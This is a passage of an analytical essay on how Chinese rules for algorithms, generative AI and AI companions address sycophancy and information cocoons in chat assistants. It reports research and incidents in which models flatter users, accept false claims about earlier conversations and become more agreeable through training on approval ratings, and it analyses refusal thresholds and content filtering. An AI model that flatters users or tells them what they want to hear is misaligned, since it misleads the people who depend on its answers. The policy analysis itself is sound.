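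Memory can also distort the answer when the assistant goes along with a false claim about an earlier conversation. Lin might write that the assistant told him last week that half the city's chargers were broken, when it had not. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, treats going along with such a claim as a distinct form of sycophancy.

Suggested follow-up questions can widen a small initial difference. If Lin taps the suggestion about objecting to the plan, it becomes his next question, and the sources, answer and suggestions that follow will probably concern objections too. He can type a different question, but tapping is easier. The recommended links on the *Science* website similarly trapped simulated readers in small groups of articles.

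### Remedies that work against each other

The simplest remedy for tailored answers is to switch memory off. The assistant would no longer take Lin's taxi into account unless he mentioned it, but more users would get the same text. If Kelley and Riedl are right about advisers, switching memory off might also make the assistant less likely to challenge him.

Telling the model not to defer to users can cause a different problem by making its answers too uncertain. When Liu and colleagues added such an instruction for the Chinese models, Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 7.2 points, but DeepSeek's and Doubao's did not improve, and some of their correct answers became "uncertain". If Lin asked about batteries, he could get a vague reply to a question that has a clear answer.

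A company could make its assistant disagree with users, but they may like it less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, including a ban on single-use plastics, with versions of the same model. In a separate test, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time under pressure from a user, against 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version. Participants in the discussions found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. They were about equally likely to change their opinions whichever version they used, though the accuracy-first one was more likely to lower their confidence. In the experiments on attitude extremity, people also saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased.

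Demand for flattery has a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users rated the extra-sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found no significant gain in ratings from adding sycophancy to the ordinary model. Companies may have little to gain by making assistants more agreeable than they are now. But they could lose users by making them much less agreeable, and if Lin left for a more agreeable assistant, his information cocoon would be the result of his own choice.

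Sameness looks easier to fix, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. But answers can vary between users without each user seeing a range of views. If the assistant picked arguments at random, Lin could get four against the ban by chance. If it used his profile to choose the variation he would like, it would be tailoring its answers again. Giving everyone the strongest arguments on both sides would deal with the cocoon, but somebody would have to choose those arguments for the whole city.

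## The 2023 rules on generative AI and general chat assistants

Neither of the two main Chinese rules for general chat assistants requires them to give both sides of the petrol-car question. The CAC and its partner agencies wrote the 2022 Provisions mainly for feeds. The Provisions probably cover assistants too, but their duties fit an assistant's memory, search results and suggestions much better than its answers. The 2023 Measures deal with generative AI directly, but they address diversity only in training data.

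The 2026 rules on AI companions address flattery, but they don't apply to ordinary question-answering and work assistants, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of AI regulation by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). For an assistant like Doubao, that leaves the two older rules, at least while it only answers questions.

### Whether the 2022 Provisions cover assistants

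The argument that the Provisions cover chat assistants starts from Article 2, which applies them to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide online information services in mainland China. The article defines this technology as the use of certain types of algorithm to provide information to users. The first type it lists is *shengcheng hecheng*, which Toner and colleagues translate as "generative or synthetic". An assistant uses a language model to generate text that gives the user information, so on this reading Doubao and DeepSeek are recommendation services.

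A language model is almost certainly a generative algorithm. A company could object that the authorities settled the category's wording in 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and were probably thinking of faked videos and cloned voices. That would fit with Article 9, which requires platforms to label synthetic content before it spreads further, and Article 13, which bans generating fake news. But Article 2 doesn't limit the category to video or to fakes, and regulators who write a broad category usually want it to cover later inventions.

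The phrase about providing information is a little more open to argument. Article 2 uses the verb *tigong* ("provide"), which is broader than the verb Xie and colleagues use. They describe the Provisions as covering companies that "push" (*tuisong*) information to users, and an assistant that waits for a question doesn't push anything. Their examples are news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping. None of these is a chat assistant, but search rankings also begin with a user's request. The three lawyers also list generative algorithms as covered, so their overview supports coverage.

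Article 17 of the 2023 Measures also requires companies whose generative services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms in accordance with the 2022 Provisions, according to the translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The Library of Congress (2023) likewise concludes that the Provisions' filing requirements apply to these services.

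That conclusion is only about filing. A company's lawyer could argue that the Measures borrow only the filing procedure, because the CAC would not have needed to mention the Provisions in Article 17 if they already applied to every assistant. Article 12 of the same Measures weakens this argument, because it shows that Chinese regulators evidently do sometimes remind companies of rules that already bind them. It refers companies to the rules on "deep synthesis" for the labelling of generated images and video, and those rules, as Xie and colleagues describe them, already covered image generators on their own terms.

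Filing practice is only limited evidence that chat assistants must vary their answers. In *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, the head of the CAC reported that more than 1,300 generative AI services had completed filing, with over 5 billion registered users in total (Zhuang Rongwen, 2026; many people must have several accounts). But Xie and colleagues describe a separate filing for generative AI services under the 2023 Measures, and Zhuang's total appears to count those filings. The older algorithm filing is more relevant, because Article 24 of the Provisions requires a company to state what type of algorithm it uses. A company that files its language model under the "generative" heading can hardly argue later that the Provisions don't apply to it at all, but it hasn't agreed by filing that it must vary its answers.

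Both rules apply only to services provided in mainland China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. If a foreign assistant served the mainland public in breach of the rules, the CAC would, under Article 20 of the Measures, ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it. The Measures also do not cover companies and universities that use generative AI without offering it to the public.

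So the Provisions very likely cover Doubao and DeepSeek, but an article only has an effect where there is something for it to regulate. Article 20, for example, requires platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, and a news app without couriers doesn't break it by having no policy on their pay. A company could accept that its assistant falls under Article 2 and still argue that a conversation contains no list of items to scatter.

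### Fitting duties on feeds to a conversation

Besides generating text, an assistant may search the web and rank what it finds, suggest questions, and keep notes about the user. Article 2 also lists algorithms for personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, and search filtering, so these functions would fall under the Provisions even if the article did not include the word "generative".

The table matches the duties on feeds, including one item from the 2024 campaign checklist, with the nearest thing in an assistant.

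| Duty on feeds | Nearest counterpart in an assistant | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep harmful keywords out of user tags (Article 10) | Saved notes about the user | Well, but most notes are harmless and can stay |
| Let users choose or delete their tags (Article 17) | A list of notes with a delete button | Well for written notes, badly for searches through old conversations |
| Offer a non-personalised option or an off switch (Article 17) | A memory switch | Partly, because the assistant still adapts to what the user types |
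| Show fewer similar items after "not interested" (checklist) | A thumbs-down button | Badly, and it could make the assistant more agreeable |
| Remove duplicates and scatter similar items (Article 12, encouraged) | Nothing obvious in the answer | Better for search results and suggestions |
| Show mainstream-value content in prominent places (Article 11) | Suggested prompts on the opening screen | Well |
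| Build no addictive models (Article 8) | Training that rewards frequent or lengthy use | Well, but heavy use and narrow answers are different problems |
| Explain how the algorithm works (Article 16) | A page about the model, its search and its memory | Well |

De-duplication would do little more than remove a repeated sentence from the answer that Lin, the taxi driver, gets about the car ban. Scattering needs separate items, but a company could treat each argument as an item. Lin's answer had five arguments against the ban and three for it, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits out of a possible 1, so by that measure there is almost nothing to fix. Even an answer with seven arguments on one side and one on the other would score 0.54.

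The wording of Article 12 does not clearly extend to chat assistants. It lists search, ranking, selection, pushing and display, but not generation. The list ends with "etc.", so a regulator could read generation into it, but the article would still only encourage providers to act.

Article 8 might be more useful against sycophancy than it was against narrow feeds. It bans models that violate ethics as well as addictive ones, and a regulator could argue that a model that flatters people into false beliefs violates ethics. The company would answer that it never set out to build such a model and that the tendency came from users' ratings. But the same article requires the company to check regularly what its algorithms produce in use, so this defence would be weaker if its own tests had shown the problem and it had done nothing. The duty to check could therefore matter more than the ban. However,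 the article doesn't mention flattery, and a company could fairly complain that it had no warning.

**Search results** are the part of an assistant that most resembles a feed. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) explains the usual method. The software turns a question into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), compares it with the vectors of stored documents, and passes the most similar documents to the model. If Lin's question brings up five articles on drivers' costs and one on air quality, the company could cap the articles on costs at three and replace the other two with lower-ranked results. It could also remove duplicates of a news agency report.

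Lin would benefit only if the model used the added articles. He doesn't see the ranked list, just the text the model writes from it and perhaps a few links. A company could therefore scatter its search results as Article 12 encourages and still give him a one-sided answer.

Friedmann, who teaches law at Peking University, discusses generative search under copyright and unfair competition. He turns to the Provisions in the part of his article on shadow banning, where a platform quietly makes someone's posts harder to find. He doesn't connect the two subjects, but he isn't arguing that assistants fall outside Article 2, since his main concern is the harm to websites. That harm could also reduce variety in the long run. He cites an estimate that ten large technology publications each lost between 30 and 90 per cent of their traffic from Google. If such sites close, an assistant will have fewer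 sources to search, however well it scatters them.

**Suggestions.** The prompts on an assistant's opening screen resemble the front pages and lists of selected topics where Article 11 requires mainstream-value content. A company could comply by suggesting a question about the government's plans for cleaner transport. Scattering, which companies are encouraged but not required to do, would also be easy here. For example, three follow-up questions under Lin's answer could cover drivers' possible objections, air quality and what other cities have done.

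**Memory.** The rules on user tags suit saved notes well. Lin should be able to find the note about his taxi and delete it. Article 11 of the 2023 Measures also lets him ask the company to correct or add to his personal information, so he could have "opposes electric cars" changed to "worried about charging queues". This is a finer adjustment than the 2022 Provisions offer for tags, which users can choose or delete. These rules are harder to apply to an assistant that searches old conversations instead of keeping notes, because it may have no entry about taxis to correct.

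Article 17 lets companies offer users either a non-personalised option or a way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. If a user turns it off, the company must stop the service at once. Taken literally, this second option would leave an assistant unable to respond, because it can't work without its generative algorithm. For an assistant, the natural version of the non-personalised option is a switch that turns memory off.

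Turning memory off wouldn't stop the assistant from agreeing with what Lin types in the current conversation. Deleting a single note might do even less. Lin might get fewer facts about taxis but just as much agreement, since almost any profile seems to make models more agreeable.

The "not interested" button is the checklist item that suits chat assistants least. On a video app it has roughly one meaning, but a thumbs-down on an answer can mean that the answer was wrong, rude or too long, or that Lin didn't like hearing that bans reduce asthma. If the company trains its model on these ratings, it risks making the model sycophantic, as happened with OpenAI's update of April 2025. An inspector who insisted on the button could therefore make the assistant's answers narrower.

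*别躲，与算法“共舞”*, an August 2026 article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, says that people used to talk about algorithms as a way of guessing what they would like, but that with large models, algorithms no longer just pick ready-made items from an existing pool. A supporter of broad coverage could take this difference between feeds and assistants as a reason to update the duties, while a company could argue that it shows the present duties don't fit. I think the company has the stronger argument about an assistant's answers, but not about its memory and suggestions.

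### What the 2023 Measures add

The word "diversity" appears in only one of the Measures' 24 articles, Article 7, which requires companies to take effective measures to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The Measures set no similar requirement for answers.

Diverse training data can still produce uniform answers. If 60 per cent of the articles on car bans in a model's training data support them and 40 per cent oppose them, the entropy of the positions is 0.97 bits. A model that always gave the most common position would support the bans every time, so the entropy of its answers would be 0. Real models are rarely this crude and often set out both sides when asked. But a model's answers also depend on later training, including training on human approval, and Article 7 calls only for varied training data.

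Article 10 requires companies to guide people towards a "scientific understanding" and lawful use of generative AI, and to take effective measures to keep minors from relying on it too much or becoming addicted.

A company could fulfil its duty of guidance in ways that counter cocoons. It might warn Lin that its assistant tends to agree with people, show him when a saved note has influenced an answer, or suggest that he ask for the best argument on the other side. But it could also just post a line saying that AI makes mistakes, and Article 10 gives an inspector little basis for demanding more. The duty on over-reliance is firmer, but it covers only minors and concerns how much they depend on the assistant. It wouldn't apply to a 15-year-old who asks one question a week and gets a one-sided answer.

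Other parts of the Measures probably discourage variety. Article 4 requires companies to uphold the core socialist values and bans content that, among other things, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 9 makes the company responsible as the *producer* of what its assistant writes. If a video app shows the basketball fan an article criticising a government policy, the app's operator can point to an approved publisher as the source. But if an assistant puts the same criticism into its own words, the company is the author. No rule rewards the company for including the criticism, so a cautious company will leave it out.

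A company that finds illegal content must also stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities (Article 14). The Measures require no corresponding step when an answer leaves out a lawful opinion.

The Measures' own penalties are modest and include no fines. Article 21 applies the penalties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. For an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, suspension would be far worse than a fine.

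Article 19 obliges companies to explain the sources and types of their training data, the rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work, and to give inspectors technical help. An inspector could use these powers to study sycophancy or one-sided answers, but would then have to find a duty that the company had broken.

### The standard on training data and refusals

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, turns the general duties in the Measures into requirements that inspectors can count. The full Chinese text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing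 and evaluation, so a company that has to file its assistant has good reason to meet it.

| Subject | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Variety of training sources | More than one source for each language and each type of data, such as text or images |
| Foreign data | A "reasonable" combination with domestic data |
| Illegal or harmful content in a source | No use of the source if a sample shows more than 5 per cent |
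| Training data after filtering | At least 96 per cent acceptable in a manual check, and 98 per cent in an automated one |
| Generated content | At least 90 per cent free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5 per cent refused |

The rule on variety is easy to meet. A "source" can be a single domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset, so two state news websites would count as two sources even if they carried the same reports. An assessor checks that the company has a policy on diverse sources, that each language and type of data comes from several sources, and that any foreign data is in reasonable proportion, though the standard gives no figure for this.

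The 5 per cent rule can work against variety. If a company samples 1,000 pages of a discussion site and finds that 60 contain one of the listed risks, it must leave out the whole site, including the 940 pages that passed. The 29 risks that count towards the 5 per cent include copyright infringement and privacy breaches as well as political offences, so a site might fail for reasons unrelated to opinion. Still, sites where people argue freely about politics are more likely to fail than official ones.

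The standard may call for diverse sources as a safety measure, which is a separate question from whether users hear more opinions. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a translation of a national framework from the committee that also proposed this standard, treats a lack of diverse sources, together with false and biased material, as a cause of harmful output, including "illegal, malicious, or extreme information".

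The standard comes closest to requiring varied answers in its rules for annotators, who write or label example responses for training. Their instructions must help them produce material that is true, accurate, objective and diverse in ways that suit the field. An assessor checks that the instructions contain specific rules on each of these qualities. A company could meet the diversity requirement by teaching its model to set out both sides of a dispute, or just as well with a varied set of recipes, poems and maths problems.

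Under the rules, a model must refuse questions that are clearly extreme or clearly meant to draw out illegal or harmful content, and it should answer everything else. To test this, an assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of two banks, which must each contain at least 500. The first bank has questions the model should refuse, covering 17 risks that include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and several kinds of discrimination. The second has questions it should answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, national image, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects like health and gender. If the assessor draws exactly 300 from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and may refuse no more than 15 from the second.

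The limit of 15 restrains censorship through refusals to answer. Without it, a company could avoid trouble by having its assistant refuse every question containing the word "China". The regulators evidently want assistants to talk about the country's history and government.

But the limit applies to the whole sample, so a model can pass while refusing every question on one subject. The smallest permitted bank has 500 questions, and only 20 of them have to be about the political system. A model that refused only those 20 would be refusing 4 per cent of the bank, and it would pass about 95 per cent of the time in random samples of 300 questions.

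These are pass marks, and they don't measure how often Doubao or DeepSeek refuses political questions. The finished service may well refuse more often than the model alone, because the standard defines generated content as the model's direct output and has companies screen users' questions separately with keywords or classifiers. Its recommended keyword library has at least 10,000 entries and is updated weekly. Users who enter too many forbidden inputs in a day can temporarily lose access. Someone who tests a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model would miss these controls, and someone who tests only the app can't easily tell whether the model or the filter refused.

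### When an answer is narrower than a refusal

If the model refuses to answer, Zhao at least knows she must look elsewhere. She is worse off if it answers fluently but leaves something out, because she has no reason to suspect the omission. The refusal test doesn't detect such omissions, since it records only whether the model answered.

Other tests in the standard push answers towards the official view. In the test of generated content, an answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks, which include harming the national image. A model therefore has to answer questions about China's political system, within the 5 per cent allowance, without making the country look bad. It can describe how the system works, but its explanation of why some people object to it will be more cautious.

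Even accuracy involves some conformity. Under the standard, companies should bring the data and statements in generated content closer to scientific common knowledge and "mainstream perception" (*zhuliu renzhi*), as translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This is harmless for the boiling point of water, but on a disputed question of policy a minority view may be right, and a company that treats distance from the mainstream as a kind of error will train its model to play such views down. The model could play down Lin's opposition to the car ban, for example, if most experts and officials support the ban.

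But censorship is only part of what the standard does. Of its 31 risks, nine are forms of discrimination and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. Two more concern inaccurate or useless content in sensitive fields like medicine. A regulator in a liberal democracy would recognise most of these. The eight risks listed under socialist core values include the political ones, but also terrorism and pornography. In CSET's view, the draft of a companion standard on training data has a similarly mixed idea of safety, which includes protecting people from physical harm and disinformation but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

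The regulators defend content control as protection for the public and, openly, for the Party's rule. In his *Qiushi* article, Zhuang warns that a foul online environment would damage mainstream values, corrupt social morals and dissolve the consensus on development. He quotes Xi Jinping's warning that a party that cannot master the internet cannot stay in power for long. He also points to deepfakes, false information and fraud, which worry people in every country.

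Lin and Zhao would get the same approved account of national politics, so they wouldn't be in cocoons in Sunstein's sense, but they would hear little real disagreement about it. The rules do the least damage on subjects without a fixed official line, which may include a city's plan for petrol cars, at least until the city announces its decision.

It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. CSET doubts that its more demanding parts are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A company that releases a new model every few months has to repeat its assessment after each important update, and it will be tempted to rush. Companies that do so may apply both the content controls and the requirement for diverse sources less strictly than the standard demands.

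### Official signs of a wider duty

The clearest official link between AI and information cocoons is in the 2024 framework, a non-binding document from the standards committee TC260. Under "cognitive risks", it says AI can make cocoons worse by collecting information about users, analysing their needs, intentions and habits, and then offering them "formulaic and tailored information and service". That description would fit an assistant with memory fairly well, but it would also fit the news app Toutiao.

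As a remedy, the framework calls for strict measures against the abuse of AI systems that gather and analyse users' inquiries to work out their identity, preferences and "personal mindset". The word "inquiries" fits chat assistants better than feeds, which learn mainly from clicks and viewing time. If the CAC turned this into a binding rule, a company might have to stop its assistant from using Lin's questions to infer that he opposes the ban. The assistant could still agree with him once he said so. The framework doesn't propose that AI systems offer people more varied views.

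TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it has detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, from development to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that it responds to recent advances in AI while keeping the Party's "unwavering focus" on risks from information content. According to China Daily, the new version also warns that products built on human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent and so shape their behaviour. This concern overlaps with the one about information cocoons, because an assistant that people trust like a friend could narrow their views quite effectively, although an impersonal assistant can be just as one-sided.

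Zhuang's article of 1 December 2026 leaves little doubt that the CAC regards assistants as its business. It is the most recent sign of the CAC's view, and Zhuang is the official with the most say. He writes that governance is expanding from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf), and from managing content to managing conduct and the companies and people responsible.

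Zhuang still attributes information cocoons to algorithms rather than to large models or agents. He divides the risks of new technology among these three causes. Large models bring deepfakes, false information and poisoned training data. Agents make their own decisions, and criminals can exploit them. The use of algorithms in every field brings information cocoons, induced addiction and algorithmic bias. His list of the CAC's achievements includes "one-tap cocoon breaking", a tool for feeds.

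The arrangement of a sentence in a political article is weak evidence, and Zhuang may not have meant to exempt assistants, since a language model is an algorithm too. Still, he had an obvious opportunity to connect cocoons with large models and did not take it. He mentions models and agents separately, as new channels that require officials to communicate their message better. This reflects the fear that citizens won't hear the state, and it suggests that if the CAC ever asks assistants to broaden what they tell people, it may begin with official content.

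Zhuang also announces plans to revise the State Council's 2000 measures on internet information services. Because the measures are an administrative regulation, the revised text could set a substantial fine for breaching a duty against cocoons and define that duty to include generated answers, though he doesn't say it will do either.

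## The 2026 rules on human-like AI companions

The 2026 Measures are the first Chinese rules written specifically for human-like conversation with AI. Unlike the 2022 Provisions and the 2023 Measures, they ban flattery. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual boyfriend.

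Officials were worried mainly about dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20 per cent of whom said they wanted to talk only to AI. But people also take advice from companions. Cheng Lu, who talked to a Doubao character for more than a year, says in *“擦边”，一夜终结* (China Newsweek, 2026) that she discussed everything with it, from her health and money to whether to buy a bottle of water before an exam. If a companion consulted this often always agrees, it can narrow what the user learns as well as whom they talk to.

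Chen Zihan (2026), in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, argues that an AI companion's messages can each be lawful but together amount to emotional manipulation and a closed loop of thinking. A regulator who only deletes bad content will miss this, so Chen thinks regulators have to examine how companies design the product and what they want it to achieve.

### What the ban on catering covers

Article 8 prohibits seven activities. The first four are about generating harmful content. The fifth is about conduct and has three parts: excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Translators disagree about how these parts relate to each other, and therefore about whether the article bans catering by itself.

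| Version | How it joins the three parts | What a company would have to do to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) | Catering that induces dependence and damages relationships | All three, as a chain of cause and effect |
| Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) | "and" | Probably all three |
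| Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) | "or" | Any one |
| Chinese summary in 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) | A list of three kinds of content | Unclear |

The Chinese wording, which Economic Information Daily printed in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), supports a fourth reading. The comma that Chinese uses only for lists (、) separates the first two parts, and an ordinary comma precedes the third, so the first two look like a pair and the third like their result. On this reading, a company breaks the rule if it damages the user's relationships by catering excessively to the user or inducing dependence. The next item in Article 8, on manipulation, also ends with a harm after an ordinary comma, and there Latham & Watkins translate the harm as a result.

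Suppose Lin, the taxi driver, opens a companion app once a week and tells it about a quarrel with his brother. The companion assures him he is completely right, and he stops speaking to his brother. This is quite plausible, since Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to make amends after talking to a sycophantic model. The companion has catered to Lin and damaged a relationship, but Lin doesn't depend on the app. The company has broken the rule if we read it as the punctuation suggests, but not if we follow City-Yuwa's translation. If the companion just agrees with everything Lin says about petrol cars, and he stays on good terms with his family, the company has broken the rule only in the version with "or".

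It is also unclear whether an inspector must show actual damage. Article 8(4) bans content that "may" affect the health of minors. The clause on catering has no "may", which suggests that a risk to relationships isn't enough. Inspectors would then need to know about users' private lives, and few companies will have records of their users' personal relationships.

The drafting history supports this reading. The CAC's draft of December 2025, which the news site Huanqiu (2025) published in full, didn't mention catering. One item banned both false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour and services that damage social relationships. The agencies later added catering and dependence before the mention of damage, probably as ways of causing it. One could argue that they added catering because they objected to it in itself, but the word "excessively" implies that some catering is allowed.

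The agencies also changed the clause on manipulation. The draft banned using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The final Article 8(6) mentions only "emotional manipulation and other means", and it applies only if the company also harms the user's lawful rights and interests. Suppose Lin's companion tells him only about cities that dropped their bans on petrol cars, and he buys a new petrol taxi a year before his own city bans them. He could have complained of misleading information under the draft, but under the final text he would have to argue that a one-sided answer is a means similar to emotional manipulation. That argument would be weak if the companion only listed facts.

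### The duties that support the ban

Some of the other duties may be easier to enforce because they don't depend on harm to a relationship. Article 10 bars a company from making it a goal of its service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. An inspector could look for such a goal in internal documents, such as a plan that rewards the product team when users spend more hours a day with their companions. The company would say that it wanted a popular product and that dependence was a side effect.

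The same article requires companies to monitor their services and correct what City-Yuwa translates as "systematic errors". A regulator could try to apply this duty to a companion that always sides with its user, since that bias is systematic. The agencies more likely meant malfunctions and security problems, because the same sentence also covers safety incidents and server logs.

Article 11 requires companies to make their training data more diverse, but as in the 2023 Measures, this duty covers only the data. The same item includes two methods for making output safer: negative sampling, which shows a model examples of what to avoid, and adversarial training, which exposes it to difficult or hostile inputs. A company could use flattering answers as the examples to avoid, but the article doesn't require it.

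Article 18 requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Lin gets two reminders if he talks to his companion for five hours without stopping, but may get none if he talks for five and a half hours split into three equal sessions. Companies must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice when someone shows signs of dependence, but neither these notices nor the reminders change what the companion says next.

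Companies must also carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Article 22). Smaller companies aren't exempt, because an assessment is also required when a company launches a companion service, adds a companion function or makes a major technical change, or when a service poses a risk to national security or the public interest. Article 23 lists what the assessment must focus on, including training data, how long people use the service, their ages, and how the company handles users in crisis. The list doesn't mention catering to users or variety, although a catch-all item could cover them, so an assessment may not measure how often a companion agrees with its users.

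Under Article 26, companies must file their algorithms as the 2022 Provisions require, and the cyberspace authorities review the filings every year. Latham & Watkins says the 2026 Measures supplement the earlier rules, so companies that offer AI companions must follow both. App stores must check the assessments and filings before they list a companion app.

The draft contained no fines. The final Article 30 follows the pattern of the 2022 Provisions. Where no higher law sets a penalty, officials first warn or publicly criticize the company and order it to correct the problem. A company that refuses, or whose case is serious, can lose the right to provide the service and be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

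### Which services count as companions

The draft applied to any product that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) took it to include personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. The final Article 2 is narrower. It requires the emotional interaction to be continuing, and it excludes customer service, knowledge question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. These exclusions apply only if the service doesn't involve such interaction, so calling a companion a study tool doesn't exempt it.

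The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat continuity as the decisive test, which a single customer service conversation would fail. But a work assistant that someone uses every day is also continuous. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the Measures leave "emotional interaction" too vague, and suggest four signs of it, not all of which need to be present. The table applies these signs to three services.

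| Sign of emotional interaction | Companion app | General assistant with a warm persona and memory | Homework tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues over many exchanges | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The service responds to this user's history and preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes, as regards schoolwork |
| It extends to comfort or company | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Its main purpose isn't a practical task | Yes | No | No |

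The companion app is clearly covered. It remembers what Lin did yesterday, asks how he is feeling and exists to keep him company.

General assistants are the hardest case. Suppose one calls Lin by his nickname, remembers his taxi and his bad back, and asks about both before it answers a question on the car ban. Its maker would say it offers knowledge question-answering in a friendly voice. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, partly supports the maker, since she thinks the test is whether the core service aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship. But she also doubts that regulating by type of service can work, because people can become emotionally dependent on general assistants such as ChatGPT.

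Other experts pay more attention to functions. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 科技日报 (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026) that long-term memory and an assigned role can produce continuing emotional interaction. Article 22 also refers to companies *adding* companion functions, so one part of a general assistant could be covered while the rest is not. Under this reading, which seems the most sensible, the Measures would cover a mode in which the assistant comforts Lin every evening, but not his question about the ban. He might move between the two in one conversation, and the company would have to decide which rules applied to each reply.

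Zhao's 12-year-old daughter uses the tutor for fractions. It praises her and has a cartoon face, but it remains a study tool unless it starts offering her regular companionship. If it did, its provider would need a parent's consent, because she is under 14, and the tutor could not play a virtual relative or partner. Dong and Wang's proposals would exclude tools that explain school subjects but include products that simulate a relationship between teacher and pupil, which would not settle every case of this kind. A tutor that tells the girl her wrong answer is right because she seems sure of it could still fall outside the Measures.

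Foreign assistants may also fall outside the 2026 Measures. Latham & Watkins notes that, unlike the 2023 Measures, they don't mention foreign providers, and thinks they are unlikely to apply to offshore companies.

### Enforcement since July 2026

The largest companies responded by moving companions out of their general assistants. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its feature for AI characters (which Chinese companies call "agents") on 30 June. Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced they would close theirs on 15 July. Doubao's notice cited "product adjustments" and directed users to a separate companion app, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). On the afternoon of the deadline, Beijing News found that users could still open existing characters on both apps but could no longer create new ones on Doubao (*告别“赛博恋人”？*, 2026). Doubao had removed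 the tab by that evening.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the retreat in *拟人化互动服务之变*, published by the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (2026). She said the rules never covered tools that look things up or write documents, but a tool that quietly adds "emotional memory" and gradually becomes a companion would break them. Users had created so many characters that a platform could hardly check each one, she said, so closing the feature was the safest course. Tian Feng, who heads a technology research institute, said Shanghai's cyberspace office had already removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules.

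The closures kept the ordinary assistants outside the scope set by Article 2, so the ban on catering to users doesn't apply to them. But the closures did not make those assistants less agreeable. A company can still train Doubao on users' approval, as long as Doubao answers questions and doesn't offer emotional comfort.

Officials have mostly acted against sexual content and weak protection of children. In the spring, Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps and found sexually suggestive characters and youth modes that users could skip with one tap. One app, EchoMe, disappeared from app stores after the local cyberspace office in Hangzhou intervened in May. Another, MoMood, suspended its service that month. Its redesigned version offers minors only English practice and a character for talking through their feelings. These changes came before the Measures took effect, so officials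 must have relied on older rules or on persuasion.

On 20 July the CAC said a special campaign would target AI software that creates unsuitable characters or produces suggestive and vulgar content. The newspaper's account, which runs to 21 July, mentions no fines under Article 30 and no case about flattery. The newspaper did find an app that still offered sexualised characters after the deadline, including a 16-year-old girl. A regulator facing problems like that has good reason to leave software that caters to users until later, and a picture is also much easier to judge than a pattern of agreement.

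Some users lost companions that mattered to them. Yang Shuming had built a character from the voice and memories of her boyfriend, who died in a car accident in late June. She received the closure notice four days after she finished it. She told China Newsweek that it felt like losing him again. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes another woman who cried for days. The Measures allow adults to have such companions, so these losses came from companies' caution as much as from the rules.

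### Whether a ban on catering prevents cocoons

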